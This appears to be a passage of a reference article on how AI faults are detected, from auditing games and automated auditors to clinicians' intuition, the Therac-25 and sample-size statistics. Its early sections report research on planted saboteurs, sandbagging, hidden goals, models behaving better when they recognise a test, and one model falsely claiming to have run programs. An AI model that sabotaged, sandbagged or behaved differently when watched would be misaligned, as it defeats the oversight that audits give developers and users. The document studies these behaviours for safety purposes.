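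The automated auditor's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the averages obscured this because even the healthy models in the game misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. A score for "bizarre" behaviour was particularly useful to this experienced reader for choosing where to look for more definite evidence. The British team, by contrast, had been misled when they treated oddness itself as a sign of guilt.

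A researcher guessing by coin toss would get all five answers right only once in 32 games, so the result is probably not luck. But this was one game with one auditor, and the saboteurs sometimes left blatant evidence. Treutlein and colleagues expect auditing to be much harder when a model's sabotage looks like honest mistakes. No single transcript would then prove sabotage, so the auditor would have to measure average performance, which their automated auditors have not yet done effectively. Claude's users faced much the same problem in August 2025, when most of the bad answers they saw were ordinary failures.

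### Automated auditors

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers can restart an automated auditor from the same point as often as they like, so they can measure its success rate.

Anthropic built three such auditors. The first, an investigator, played the game of Marks and colleagues and won only 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The second writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher names in advance. In 88% of runs, its test correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The third has hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to read many transcripts that were only potentially concerning.

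These tasks are too different to compare directly, and Anthropic developed and tested the investigator on the same game. Still, the results suggest that checking a model for a particular fault is considerably easier than identifying an unknown one.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on a larger scale. They planted each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and secret political loyalties, in four different ways, which gave 56 models. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited the models and was told that each had a planted behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

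| Tools given to the auditor | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the most successful method, an auxiliary model writes the beginnings of many texts, and the suspect model continues them outside the usual chat format. This may reveal what the suspect model learned to hide when it answers as an assistant.

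Extra information sometimes made the auditor worse. When it had Petri's summaries to read, it questioned the suspect model only about a third as often. It detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60 when it relied on its own questions. The attempt to make models more honest caused them to confess to faults they didn't have. The auditor also repeated a mistake seen in the field cases by misidentifying a real problem. Petri's summaries described one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, and the auditor took this for flattery.

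The auditor's success rate also depended heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. An auditor's success rate on one set of planted flaws is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on another.

These percentages don't measure how often the auditor would report a fault in a healthy model, because every model in the comparison had a planted behaviour. Nine wrong guesses also carried no penalty if the tenth was right. An auditor that reports ten faults in every model could therefore score well and still be useless to a company deciding whether to withdraw a product.

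Shenoy and colleagues built an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe habits it acquired in training. On the same 56 models, an auditor with this tool succeeded 59% of the time. They put the next best method at 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the improvement may be very small. Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on the two sandbaggers from the British game. These models described something like sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers. Similar models with other planted behaviours did so in 15.8% of theirs, which gives a false-positive rate. A single such answer is weak evidence, since a sandbagger is only about twice as likely as one of the other models to give it.

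With the adapter, the copy of the model that had the secret goal admitted to 16 of its 52 habits, up from two without it, but never stated the goal behind them. An engineer who had only a list of those 16 habits might correct them one at a time and leave their common cause in place.

An automated auditor's findings also depend heavily on its instructions. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to score, from 1 to 10, how readily two models would cheat on impossible programming tasks. In two of the four combinations of auditor and model they tested, showing the auditor real software to base its scenarios on lowered the average score, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. In the other two, scores were at the bottom of the scale either way. Giving the auditor a summary of a related benchmark and records of how the model had done on it raised the score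 in all four, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase remained when the auditor got only the summary.

The tested models had not changed, so a low score may mean only that the auditor never created a situation in which the model would cheat. Because Slater and colleagues planted no flaws, their experiment can't show which scores were more accurate. They also found no consistent effect on flattery or on obedience to harmful instructions.

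### Faults that appear only in certain conditions

A planted flaw can escape ordinary tests completely if the conditions that trigger it never arise. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five small models, each with a different flaw, such as leaving out obvious safety warnings, and each paired with a twin without the flaw. The flaw appeared only when the model's instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Kane and colleagues tried ten standard techniques for provoking bad behaviour and collected 100 answers per technique from every model, including the twins. The flawed models misbehaved no more often than their twins, so an auditor with these 10,000 answers could not have told them apart.

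Kane and colleagues then trained each model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but let the training change only a small, random share of its adjustable numbers. A model that already has the behaviour in some form should need less training to display it everywhere. They measure this by comparing the limited training with training that can change everything:

R = (score for the behaviour after limited training) / (score after full training)

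If full training would bring a model's score to 80 and limited training brings it to 40, R is 0.5. The share of parameters that limited training can change usually has to be between 3% and 25%. If it is too small, neither the flawed model nor its healthy twin learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn the behaviour easily. At 5%, every flawed model showed its flaw more strongly than its twin did.

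The method also worked on faults that nobody had planted. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run a program when it has no way to run one. A large automated search had found prompts that produced this behaviour, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. At a share of 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims about running programs and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

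An auditor can use this method only if they have permission to train the model and already suspect a specific fault, because they have to write examples of it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. But their experiment includes healthy twins, which is unusual, and it shows that a model can pass thousands of checks because none of them reproduces the condition that triggers the fault. Anthropic's tests missed the Claude Code bug for the same reason, since it appeared only after an idle hour.

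### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with a customer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Berglund and colleagues in which leading models, when asked, distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with accuracy well above chance.

This can greatly reduce the value of a pass. The better evaluation in the invented example of the tester caught 95% of faults. Suppose that a faulty model recognizes this evaluation 60% of the time and then behaves perfectly. The evaluation's real sensitivity is

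0.95 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.38

The chance of a fault after a tester objects and the model then passes is now about 12%, up from 1%. More questions of the same kind would not help much if the model recognizes them all by the same signs.

It is hard to measure how often models recognize that they are being tested. For the system cards they publish with new models, companies typically use another model to search the reasoning text for remarks about being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) used this kind of search and found such remarks extremely rare, but it treats the count as a lower bound because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. A low count in a system card is therefore weak evidence that the model mistook the tests for real use.

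Researchers also disagree about how much recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour. Schoen and colleagues, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator, described in a 2026 Anthropic document, who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. That was sensible, since readers could have learned little from a good result.

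Anthropic's sabotage game included an example of how a model's recognition of a test can produce a misleading pass. One of the saboteurs correctly refused an employee's unauthorized request, but its reasoning text mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and the possibility that the situation was a test. An evaluation that scored only the action would have recorded good behaviour.

A model can also pass a test because it failed to notice something relevant. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits that give a model a task and an unrelated opportunity to weaken the controls on itself. In one scenario, several models scored zero, the best possible score, because they did not realize that an approaching shutdown would interrupt their work. They never saw the temptation, so they did not have to resist it, and a more attentive model might have behaved differently.

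Recognition matters only for faults that depend on how the model interprets its situation. It would have made no difference to the routing error that affected Claude in August 2025.

### How far the results apply to real faults

Blue teams know that something is probably wrong, so they have good reason to keep looking after several failed attempts. OpenAI's Codex squad didn't know whether there was a large fault to find. Success rates from games may therefore overstate how often ordinary investigations succeed, since people stop sooner in those. But real investigators often have more time, and they can compare a suspect version with its predecessor.

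It is also unclear whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training for one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognizable part of a model's internal activity, which could make the behaviour easier to detect than one that developed gradually. But a red team trying to win may hide a flaw better than accidental training would, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their sandbaggers unusually hard to detect. Users noticed one natural flaw, GPT-4o's flattery, almost immediately.

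Few of these studies include healthy models, and those that do are small. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice round, and they say this is too few to estimate any method's reliability. Three false accusations out of three in their game and none out of two in Anthropic's could result from a wide range of true rates.

All of these experiments also put the flaw in the model's weights. None planted a routing error, a faulty cache or a missing environment variable, although faults like these caused much of the trouble with Claude and Codex. A company could run an experiment with such faults quite cheaply by sending some employees' requests to a deliberately worse service, without telling them which days were affected, and recording when they complained.

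## How often human suspicion proves right

AI companies have published little about how often their testers' and users' suspicions prove right. Some other fields have better records. Google has checked individual processors that its engineers suspected were faulty, and medical researchers have asked doctors and nurses to record their unease about a patient before anyone knew the outcome.

### Google's unreliable processors

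A modern processor contains several cores that can calculate independently. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) describe cores in Google's data centres that passed the manufacturer's tests but occasionally miscalculated without any error message. They found a few of these "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines. One core encrypted data wrongly but reversed its own mistake when decrypting, so a test that did both steps on that core would pass, although decrypting the data on any other core would produce gibberish.

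Google's engineers usually came to suspect a core while investigating crashes or corrupted data. They then tested the core further, often with a newly written test, to try to get a wrong answer they could demonstrate. They succeeded for about half of the cores that people had suspected.

The other half were a mixture of false accusations and faults that the engineers could not reproduce. A mercurial core may fail only at a certain temperature, voltage or speed, or only with certain data. Even under the right conditions, a test of a million operations has a 37% chance of missing a core that gets one operation in a million wrong. At least half of the accusations were therefore correct. If the tests caught 80% of the cores that really were faulty, about 63 of every 100 accusations would have been correct.

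This is an impressive record, given how few cores were faulty. But these engineers had crash reports and logs that pointed to a particular machine, so their situation was more like that of Fitch, with his missing variables, than that of the testers who felt GPT-4o was slightly off. The figure also leaves out the faulty cores that nobody suspected.

### Doctors' gut feelings about sick children

Medicine offers a closer parallel to a vague unease about a system that has passed its tests. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, studied 3,890 children who saw a doctor in Flanders, Belgium. The doctors recorded their clinical assessment and whether they felt something was wrong, even if they couldn't explain why. The researchers then searched hospital records for serious infections such as pneumonia and meningitis.

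The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be severely ill. Six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. The published results imply the following counts.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor had a gut feeling** | 2 | 44 |
| **Doctor had no gut feeling** | 4 | 3,319 |

The likelihood ratio measures how much a warning sign should change one's mind. It is the share of ill children who had the sign, divided by the share of healthy children who had it:

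(2 / 6) / (44 / 3,363) ≈ 25.5

Multiplying the odds of illness before the sign by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A child whose examination was reassuring had odds of about 1 to 560 of being seriously ill, and a gut feeling raised them to 1 to 22. The gut feeling was strong evidence, yet 44 of the 46 gut feelings (96%) were false alarms, and the doctors had none about four of the six seriously ill children. By the same measure, an accusation by Google's engineers was much stronger evidence. If one machine in a thousand is faulty and half of the accusations are right, an accusation multiplies the odds of a fault by about 1,000.

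The ratio of 25.5 is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 82) because it depends on only two correctly suspected children. Van den Bruel and colleagues still consider a gut feeling a good reason to do more tests or ask a colleague with more experience of children, according to HealthDay's *Doctors' Intuition May Be Key to Spotting Infections in Kids*. That seems right, since second opinions on 46 of 3,369 children would take little effort and might catch two serious infections.

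The feeling can also be partly explained. According to *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children*, the factor most strongly associated with it was the parents' own concern. Parents can compare their child's behavior with how the child acted when healthy or during earlier illnesses, which a doctor who has just met the child can't do.

### Larger and less encouraging studies

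Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, studied a larger group, 8,394 children with a cough and respiratory infection at general practices in England. Clinicians reported a gut feeling in 20% of cases. Of these children, 1.8% went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the others. But the difference almost disappeared when the researchers allowed for age, wheezing and other recorded factors. The gut feeling seems to have mostly reflected signs the clinicians had already seen.

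These clinicians apparently understood the question more broadly than the Belgian doctors and counted many children who were plainly unwell. When Turnbull and colleagues looked only at gut feelings about children who seemed mildly ill, they still found no link with admission to hospital, but there were only 242 such children, so the study could easily have missed a link. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children they had a gut feeling about and 26% of the rest, which may have prevented some admissions. Turnbull and colleagues doubt that this explains much, since they know of little evidence that antibiotics keep such children out of hospital.

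*Value of parental concern and clinician’s gut feeling* reports on a smaller study of 162 feverish children in a hospital emergency department, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. It found gut feelings to be of limited value, especially those of doctors still in training. The three studies used different outcomes, but a comparison shows how much the base rate matters. (The likelihood ratio for the English study and the last figure for the emergency department follow from the published results.)

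| | Belgian practices, children judged not severely ill | English practices | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Children with the outcome** | 0.2% | 0.9% | 28% |
| **Likelihood ratio of a gut feeling** | 25.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| **Gut feelings that proved right** | 4% | 2% | about 55% |

Serious infection was more common in the emergency department than in the Belgian practices, so a gut feeling was right far more often there, even though it was much weaker evidence. The base rate had the same effect in the invented example of the tester who suspected a fault in an AI product.

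### Nurses' worry

Nurses spend more time with each patient than doctors do, and many hospitals let them call an emergency team because they are worried, even if the patient's vital signs are still normal. *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies of what prompts this worry and grouped the 37 signs it identified into ten types. Some are small physical changes, such as looking paler than the day before. Others concern behaviour, such as speaking less or pressing the call button more often. In the last type, the nurse is convinced that something is wrong but can't say why.

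The review shows that worry can come before a change in vital signs, but it doesn't measure how often worry is justified. Many of the studies asked nurses to describe patients who had deteriorated, or analyzed calls that nurses had already made to an emergency team. Cases in which a nurse worried and the patient recovered without incident were mostly missing, and Wu's collection of silent failures has a similar gap. Douw and colleagues say it is unclear whether patients do better when hospitals accept worry as a reason to call for help. A more recent review, *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025), notes that even the meaning of "worry" is not always clear.

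Measuring the accuracy of nurses' worry requires a record of how worried they are about every patient, including those who stay well. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) collected such records in four hospital units for *The fifth vital sign?*. Nurses scored each patient on a five-point scale at the start of a shift and again if their worry changed, and three reviewers evaluated the cases. They concluded that worry predicts deterioration within 24 hours. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift) and 169 serious outcomes, or about one for every 184 patient-shifts. With outcomes this rare, even good nurses could be wrong most of the times they worry.

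### When experts' intuition deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to explain why some professionals have excellent intuition and others do not. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders who make good decisions quickly. Despite their opposing traditions, they agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern learned from experience, often without the expert knowing what the cue was.

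This kind of skill can develop only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Kahneman and Klein give the example of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, though at first they could not say how. Researchers went through specific cases with the nurses and identified cues, some of which were new to the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. By contrast, there are almost no reliable public cues for predicting share prices, so a trader's intuition deserves little trust however long the trader has worked.

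The two conditions help explain why experience made so little difference in the studies of children. HealthDay reports that senior doctors in Belgium had gut feelings less often than junior ones, and that their feelings were no more accurate. In England, experienced clinicians had gut feelings more often, but Turnbull and colleagues again found that experience didn't make them more accurate, and point out that experience without good feedback doesn't improve intuition. The University of Oxford's *Doctors' gut feeling should not be ignored* explains that general practitioners see few serious infections, and fewer than in the past because of vaccination. Neonatal nurses see many more and learn the outcomes within days.

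Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor in the early twentieth century who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them.

They also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because a correct intuition feels the same as an incorrect one. Kahneman learned this in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Results from the officer school showed that the predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt certain.

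### People who work with AI models

People who work with language models meet these conditions only in part. A model's weights stay the same between updates, so a programmer who uses one version every day can learn which tasks it handles badly and what its mistakes look like. But a new version may behave differently. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, and someone who had learned to take rambling answers as a sign of confusion might have thought it was malfunctioning. Answers also vary randomly, which makes real patterns harder to learn.

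The feedback is good for some judgements and poor for others. A programmer often finds out within minutes whether a piece of code works, but may not learn whether the model has got worse since last month until a postmortem weeks later, if at all. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some parts of a job but not others, and think it is normal among professionals. Auditors, for example, may be expert at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at recognizing signs of fraud.

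A programmer's judgment that a particular answer is bad is therefore more reliable than a judgment that answers have become worse in general. The programmer's theory about the cause is less reliable still, because few users have had a chance to learn how a routing error or a faulty cache affects answers. The cases fit this pattern fairly well. Many Claude users in 2025 correctly noticed bad answers, but those who blamed deliberate cost-cutting were probably wrong.

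Professional testers who try every new version have more practice than most users, but they may not get better feedback on their suspicions unless somebody tells them after each release which ones were justified.

Users of AI can also make their own suspicions come true, like the typhoid doctor. A programmer who has decided that a coding agent is unreliable may interrupt it more often or give it smaller pieces of a task without the full context. The results could then get worse even if the agent has not changed. This risk is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it.

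### Trusting automation too much or too little

Even an observant operator may misjudge a system because of a general attitude to machines. In 1997 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished two ways of using automation wrongly. "Misuse" means relying on it too much, for example by failing to check what it does, which makes a missed fault more likely. "Disuse" means neglecting or switching off automation that would help, often because it has given too many false alarms. Among nurses who use a sepsis model, alert fatigue can lead to disuse, as can a false alarm about a fault in the model itself.

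Excessive trust is a particular problem for people who supervise machines. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

A 2025 trial by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, shows how wrong regular users can be about a tool's performance. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. The programmers expected the tools to shorten their work by 24% and afterwards believed they had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The tools have since become much more capable, so the slowdown may be out of date. But the programmers were wrong about whether the tools saved them time at all, which suggests that an impression of a few percent either way is unreliable without a measurement.

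Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found the opposite bias in people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. A statistical model was given the same task. Participants first saw the model's results for 15 students, their own results, both or neither. They then chose whether their earnings would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

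The model was more accurate than people, so participants would have done better on average by choosing it, but those who had seen its results were less likely to do so. Across five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human predictions saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. The effect occurred even in the two experiments about air travel, where people made almost twice as much error as the model.

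In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors, however, did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

This result is relevant to complaints that an AI system has declined, because it gives some experimental support to the idea that users can lose confidence in a system that has not changed. The statistical model was the same for everyone, and people's confidence in it fell because they had seen it make ordinary mistakes. Something similar could happen to a new user of Claude or ChatGPT during the first few weeks. The support is limited, because nobody asked the participants whether they thought the model had got worse, and a formula that predicts grades is very different from a chatbot.

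*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Earlier studies discussed in the paper found that people preferred human advice in matters of taste, such as books and jokes, and after seeing an algorithm make a mistake. The same person may therefore trust an AI system too much at first, notice an obvious error and then trust it too little.

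If so, people will react more to how visible an error is than to how serious it is. A Thai word in an English answer does little damage, but any reader can see that something is wrong. A fluent summary of a crisis that never happened, like the one Wu's assistant wrote, may do much more harm before anyone objects.

### Petrov and the missile warning

Stanislav Petrov is probably the best-known example of a person who was right to doubt a machine. On 26 September 1983, he was the officer on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The system had misclassified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

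In Huang and colleagues' terms, this was a monitor's false positive, whereas operators of AI systems have mostly doubted good results. Petrov later spoke of a gut feeling, but he also had reasons for doubt. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Even so, he recalled being only about 50% sure.

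His decision may have prevented a catastrophe, but it is weak evidence that he could tell a false warning from a real one. An officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would have made the same decision. If 99 out of 100 such warnings were false, that officer would be right 99% of the time and would miss every attack. To measure an officer's judgement, we would need to know how he responded to real attacks as well as false warnings, and there were no real attacks.

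Famous cases are also a biased sample. Petrov became famous because he was right and the stakes were enormous, and people who wrongly overrule a machine when less is at stake rarely do. Kahneman and Klein note that people who succeed by luck often come to believe they have skill, and their admirers can make the same mistake.

Petrov also had no chance to develop skilled intuition about nuclear attacks, because nobody had experience telling real attacks from false alarms. The best defence of his decision is therefore the reasons he gave, which other people can examine. The lack of confirmation from ground radar was evidence from a second instrument, although radar would have detected real missiles several minutes later than the satellites.

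## How to test a suspicion, and when to act before the result

Petrov had minutes to decide, and the only further evidence he could hope for would come from radar. People who suspect a fault in an AI system usually have days or weeks, and can run tests whose results others can check.

In a hypothetical case, an insurance company uses a language model to summarize claims. In early May, a claims handler starts to feel that the summaries are "thin", although the model's benchmark scores have not changed.

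### Recording examples and making predictions

The handler should start by saving examples, each with the full request, the answer, the date, the model's name and the settings. Bad summaries alone would show what the problem looks like but not whether it has become more common, so he should also save, say, every twentieth summary, good or bad.

Evidence can disappear before anyone knows it matters. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that relied largely on software for its safety, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a patient in Yakima, Washington, whose skin reddened in parallel stripes. The slots in the machine's blocking trays might have explained the pattern, but the hospital had discarded the trays by the time staff realized the reaction was abnormal.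 The manufacturer, AECL, wrote that no malfunction of the machine could have caused the damage, and the staff recorded the cause as unknown. They recognized the overdose only a year later, after a second patient was overdosed.

Next, the handler should write down what he expects to find if he is right. "Thin" might mean that more summaries leave out a date or an amount of money, that these omissions began around 1 May, and that they are most common in summaries of long claims. If he is wrong, the April summaries should have just as many gaps. He should also decide how large a difference would matter, which OpenAI had not done when it first counted goblins. Without such predictions, he could take almost any oddity in the May summaries as confirmation.

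### Comparing two versions fairly

The company can then run the same claims through the current version and a pinned earlier one, with identical instructions and settings. Using different claims could make the system look worse even if it hadn't changed, as with BridgeBench, where most of the apparent collapse came from new questions. If the vendor has withdrawn the earlier version, the company can resend its April requests and compare the new answers with the saved ones.

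The handler should judge the summaries without knowing which version wrote them. A colleague or a short program can remove the labels and shuffle each pair. If he prefers the older version in 28 of 40 pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation, because someone choosing by coin toss would get a result at least that high less than once in 100 attempts. They would get 23 or more about one time in five. Forty pairs are only enough to confirm a fairly obvious difference. If the older version is better in 60% of pairs, the test will usually be inconclusive.

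The company should also compare the results separately by platform, setting and user group. Leveson and Turner describe Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago whose Therac-20 might blow fuses three times a week and then run for months without trouble. He noticed that the bad periods came when a new class of students started using the machine. The students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in odd ways, and he found by experimenting that certain sequences of corrections went with blown fuses. The same error had killed patients on the Therac-25, a newer machine with related software. It was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because separate hardware circuits kept the beam off.

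Finally, the company should list everything that changed around the time the trouble started, including the claims themselves, and reverse the changes one at a time. If the summaries improve when it restores the old prompt and get worse when it puts the new one back, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the list is long, it is quicker to reverse half of the changes at once, then half of those that could still be the cause, and so on. This method finds a single cause among 64 changes in six rounds.

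Removing changes one at a time from the faulty version is better than adding them one at a time to the old version. In the made-up example of GPT-4o's reward signals, adding either change alone did no harm, but removing either one would have stopped the flattery. The method can fail when two changes each cause the same symptom, because removing one leaves the other in place. Customers can also reverse only what they control, such as the prompt, the settings or the harness version.

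### Why a fault may not reappear

Engineers naturally doubt a fault they can't reproduce, but they should doubt it less if they haven't recreated the right conditions. An accident at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, shows why.

The center's Therac-25 operator was experienced enough to type quickly. On 21 March 1986 she entered "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key through the remaining fields. When she started the treatment, the machine stopped, showed the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one she had requested. Minor stoppages were common, so she pressed the key to proceed. But the patient had received a massive overdose, and he died of its complications five months later.

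Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. An independent firm found no sign that the machine could give an electric shock, and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the calibration satisfactory. The center put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient. The machine overdosed him too, and he died three weeks later.

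Hager immediately took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After much effort they reproduced the message, but only when they edited the prescription quickly, and Hager had to practise before he could do it at will. An AECL engineer then could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the edits had to be fast.

Speed mattered because parts of the program ran at the same time. If the operator changed the mode after the program had recorded data entry as complete, one part kept the settings for X-rays while another positioned the equipment for electrons. The software apparently never checked that the settings matched the equipment's position.

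The engineers' day of testing therefore had almost no chance of catching this fault, and a month of the same tests would have been little better. Even under the right conditions, an investigator needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 100 attempts. Before concluding that there is no fault, the investigator should watch the person who reported it work as usual, with their own equipment and data. For the Claude Code bug, this would have meant leaving a session alone for an hour.

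### How many tasks a comparison needs

Many suspected declines involve no distinct event like Malfunction 54, only a few more failures in every hundred tasks. Suppose the insurer has a checklist of facts that each summary should contain, and thinks the share of complete summaries has fallen from 70% to 67%. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect such a drop, which in simplified form is

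n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the drop, 0.03. The figure 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the sensitivity at 80%, which statisticians call 80% power. V measures how much the results vary. If each version summarizes a separate sample of claims, V is the sum of the two versions' variances:

V = 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33 ≈ 0.431

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.431 / 0.03² ≈ 3,760 claims for each version

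By the same formula, two runs of 500 tasks can reliably detect only a drop of about eight points.

If both versions summarize the same claims, the insurer can look only at those where one succeeds and the other fails, as Kübler and colleagues did. Suppose this happens with a share d = 10% of the claims. Then

V = d − δ² = 0.10 − 0.0009 = 0.0991

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.0991 / 0.03² ≈ 865 claims

The usual sample-size formula for McNemar's test, a method for comparing paired yes-or-no results, is slightly different and gives about 870 claims. If the drop is real, the new version should fail on about 57 of these that the old one got right, and succeed on about 30 that the old one got wrong.

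The true disagreement rate may be higher than 10%, since two runs of the same model can disagree that often through sampling noise. If it is 20%, the insurer would need about 1,740 claims. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results. In an example with 198 questions, asking each ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. He advises against reducing the model's randomness to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour under test and can bias the result.

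The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but ten questions about one document partly measure the same thing. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this overlap made the standard error about three times as large, so the test would need about nine times as many questions for the same precision.

A good guess about where the fault lies can reduce the testing needed far more than a better formula can. If the fault affects only a tenth of claims, the drop among those claims is ten times the drop in the overall average, so testing them alone takes roughly a hundredth as many tasks.

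### Repeated checks and many metrics

The false alarm rate of 5% applies to one test that the company planned in advance. If the company checks the results at ten evenly spaced points during the test and stops as soon as a difference looks significant, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) calls ordinary significance tests "wholly unreliable" for people who make decisions while continuously monitoring an A/B test. A simulation in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) used survey data with no real effects and checked the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while tests designed for continuous checking kept the false positive rate below 5%.

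One remedy is to schedule the checks in advance and set a stricter standard at each, as researchers do in clinical trials. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) considers this typically infeasible for online experiments. It recommends confidence sequences, margins of error that remain valid however often someone checks the results. They are wider than ordinary margins, so a company usually needs more data to detect the same drop.

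Using many metrics also raises the chance of a false alarm, which was a weakness of OpenAI's seven-factor models of Codex use. With 20 independent metrics, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Requiring each metric to reach the 0.25% level (5% divided by 20) solves this but makes real faults harder to detect. It is often better to choose one main metric beforehand and treat surprises in the others as suspicions to test on new data. The same applies to splitting results by group, because a company that compares enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance.

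### Monitoring a service from outside

Customers can't inspect a provider's servers, but they can test whether its answers have changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, whose audit of Llama services is mentioned at the start of this reference, collected several answers to each prompt from a service and from the published model. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same character or token, and then calculated

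D = (similarity within the service's answers) + (similarity within the model's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets)

If the service runs the published model unaltered, its answers should resemble the model's answers as much as they resemble each other, and D should be close to zero. An auditor can test whether D is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating D after each shuffle.

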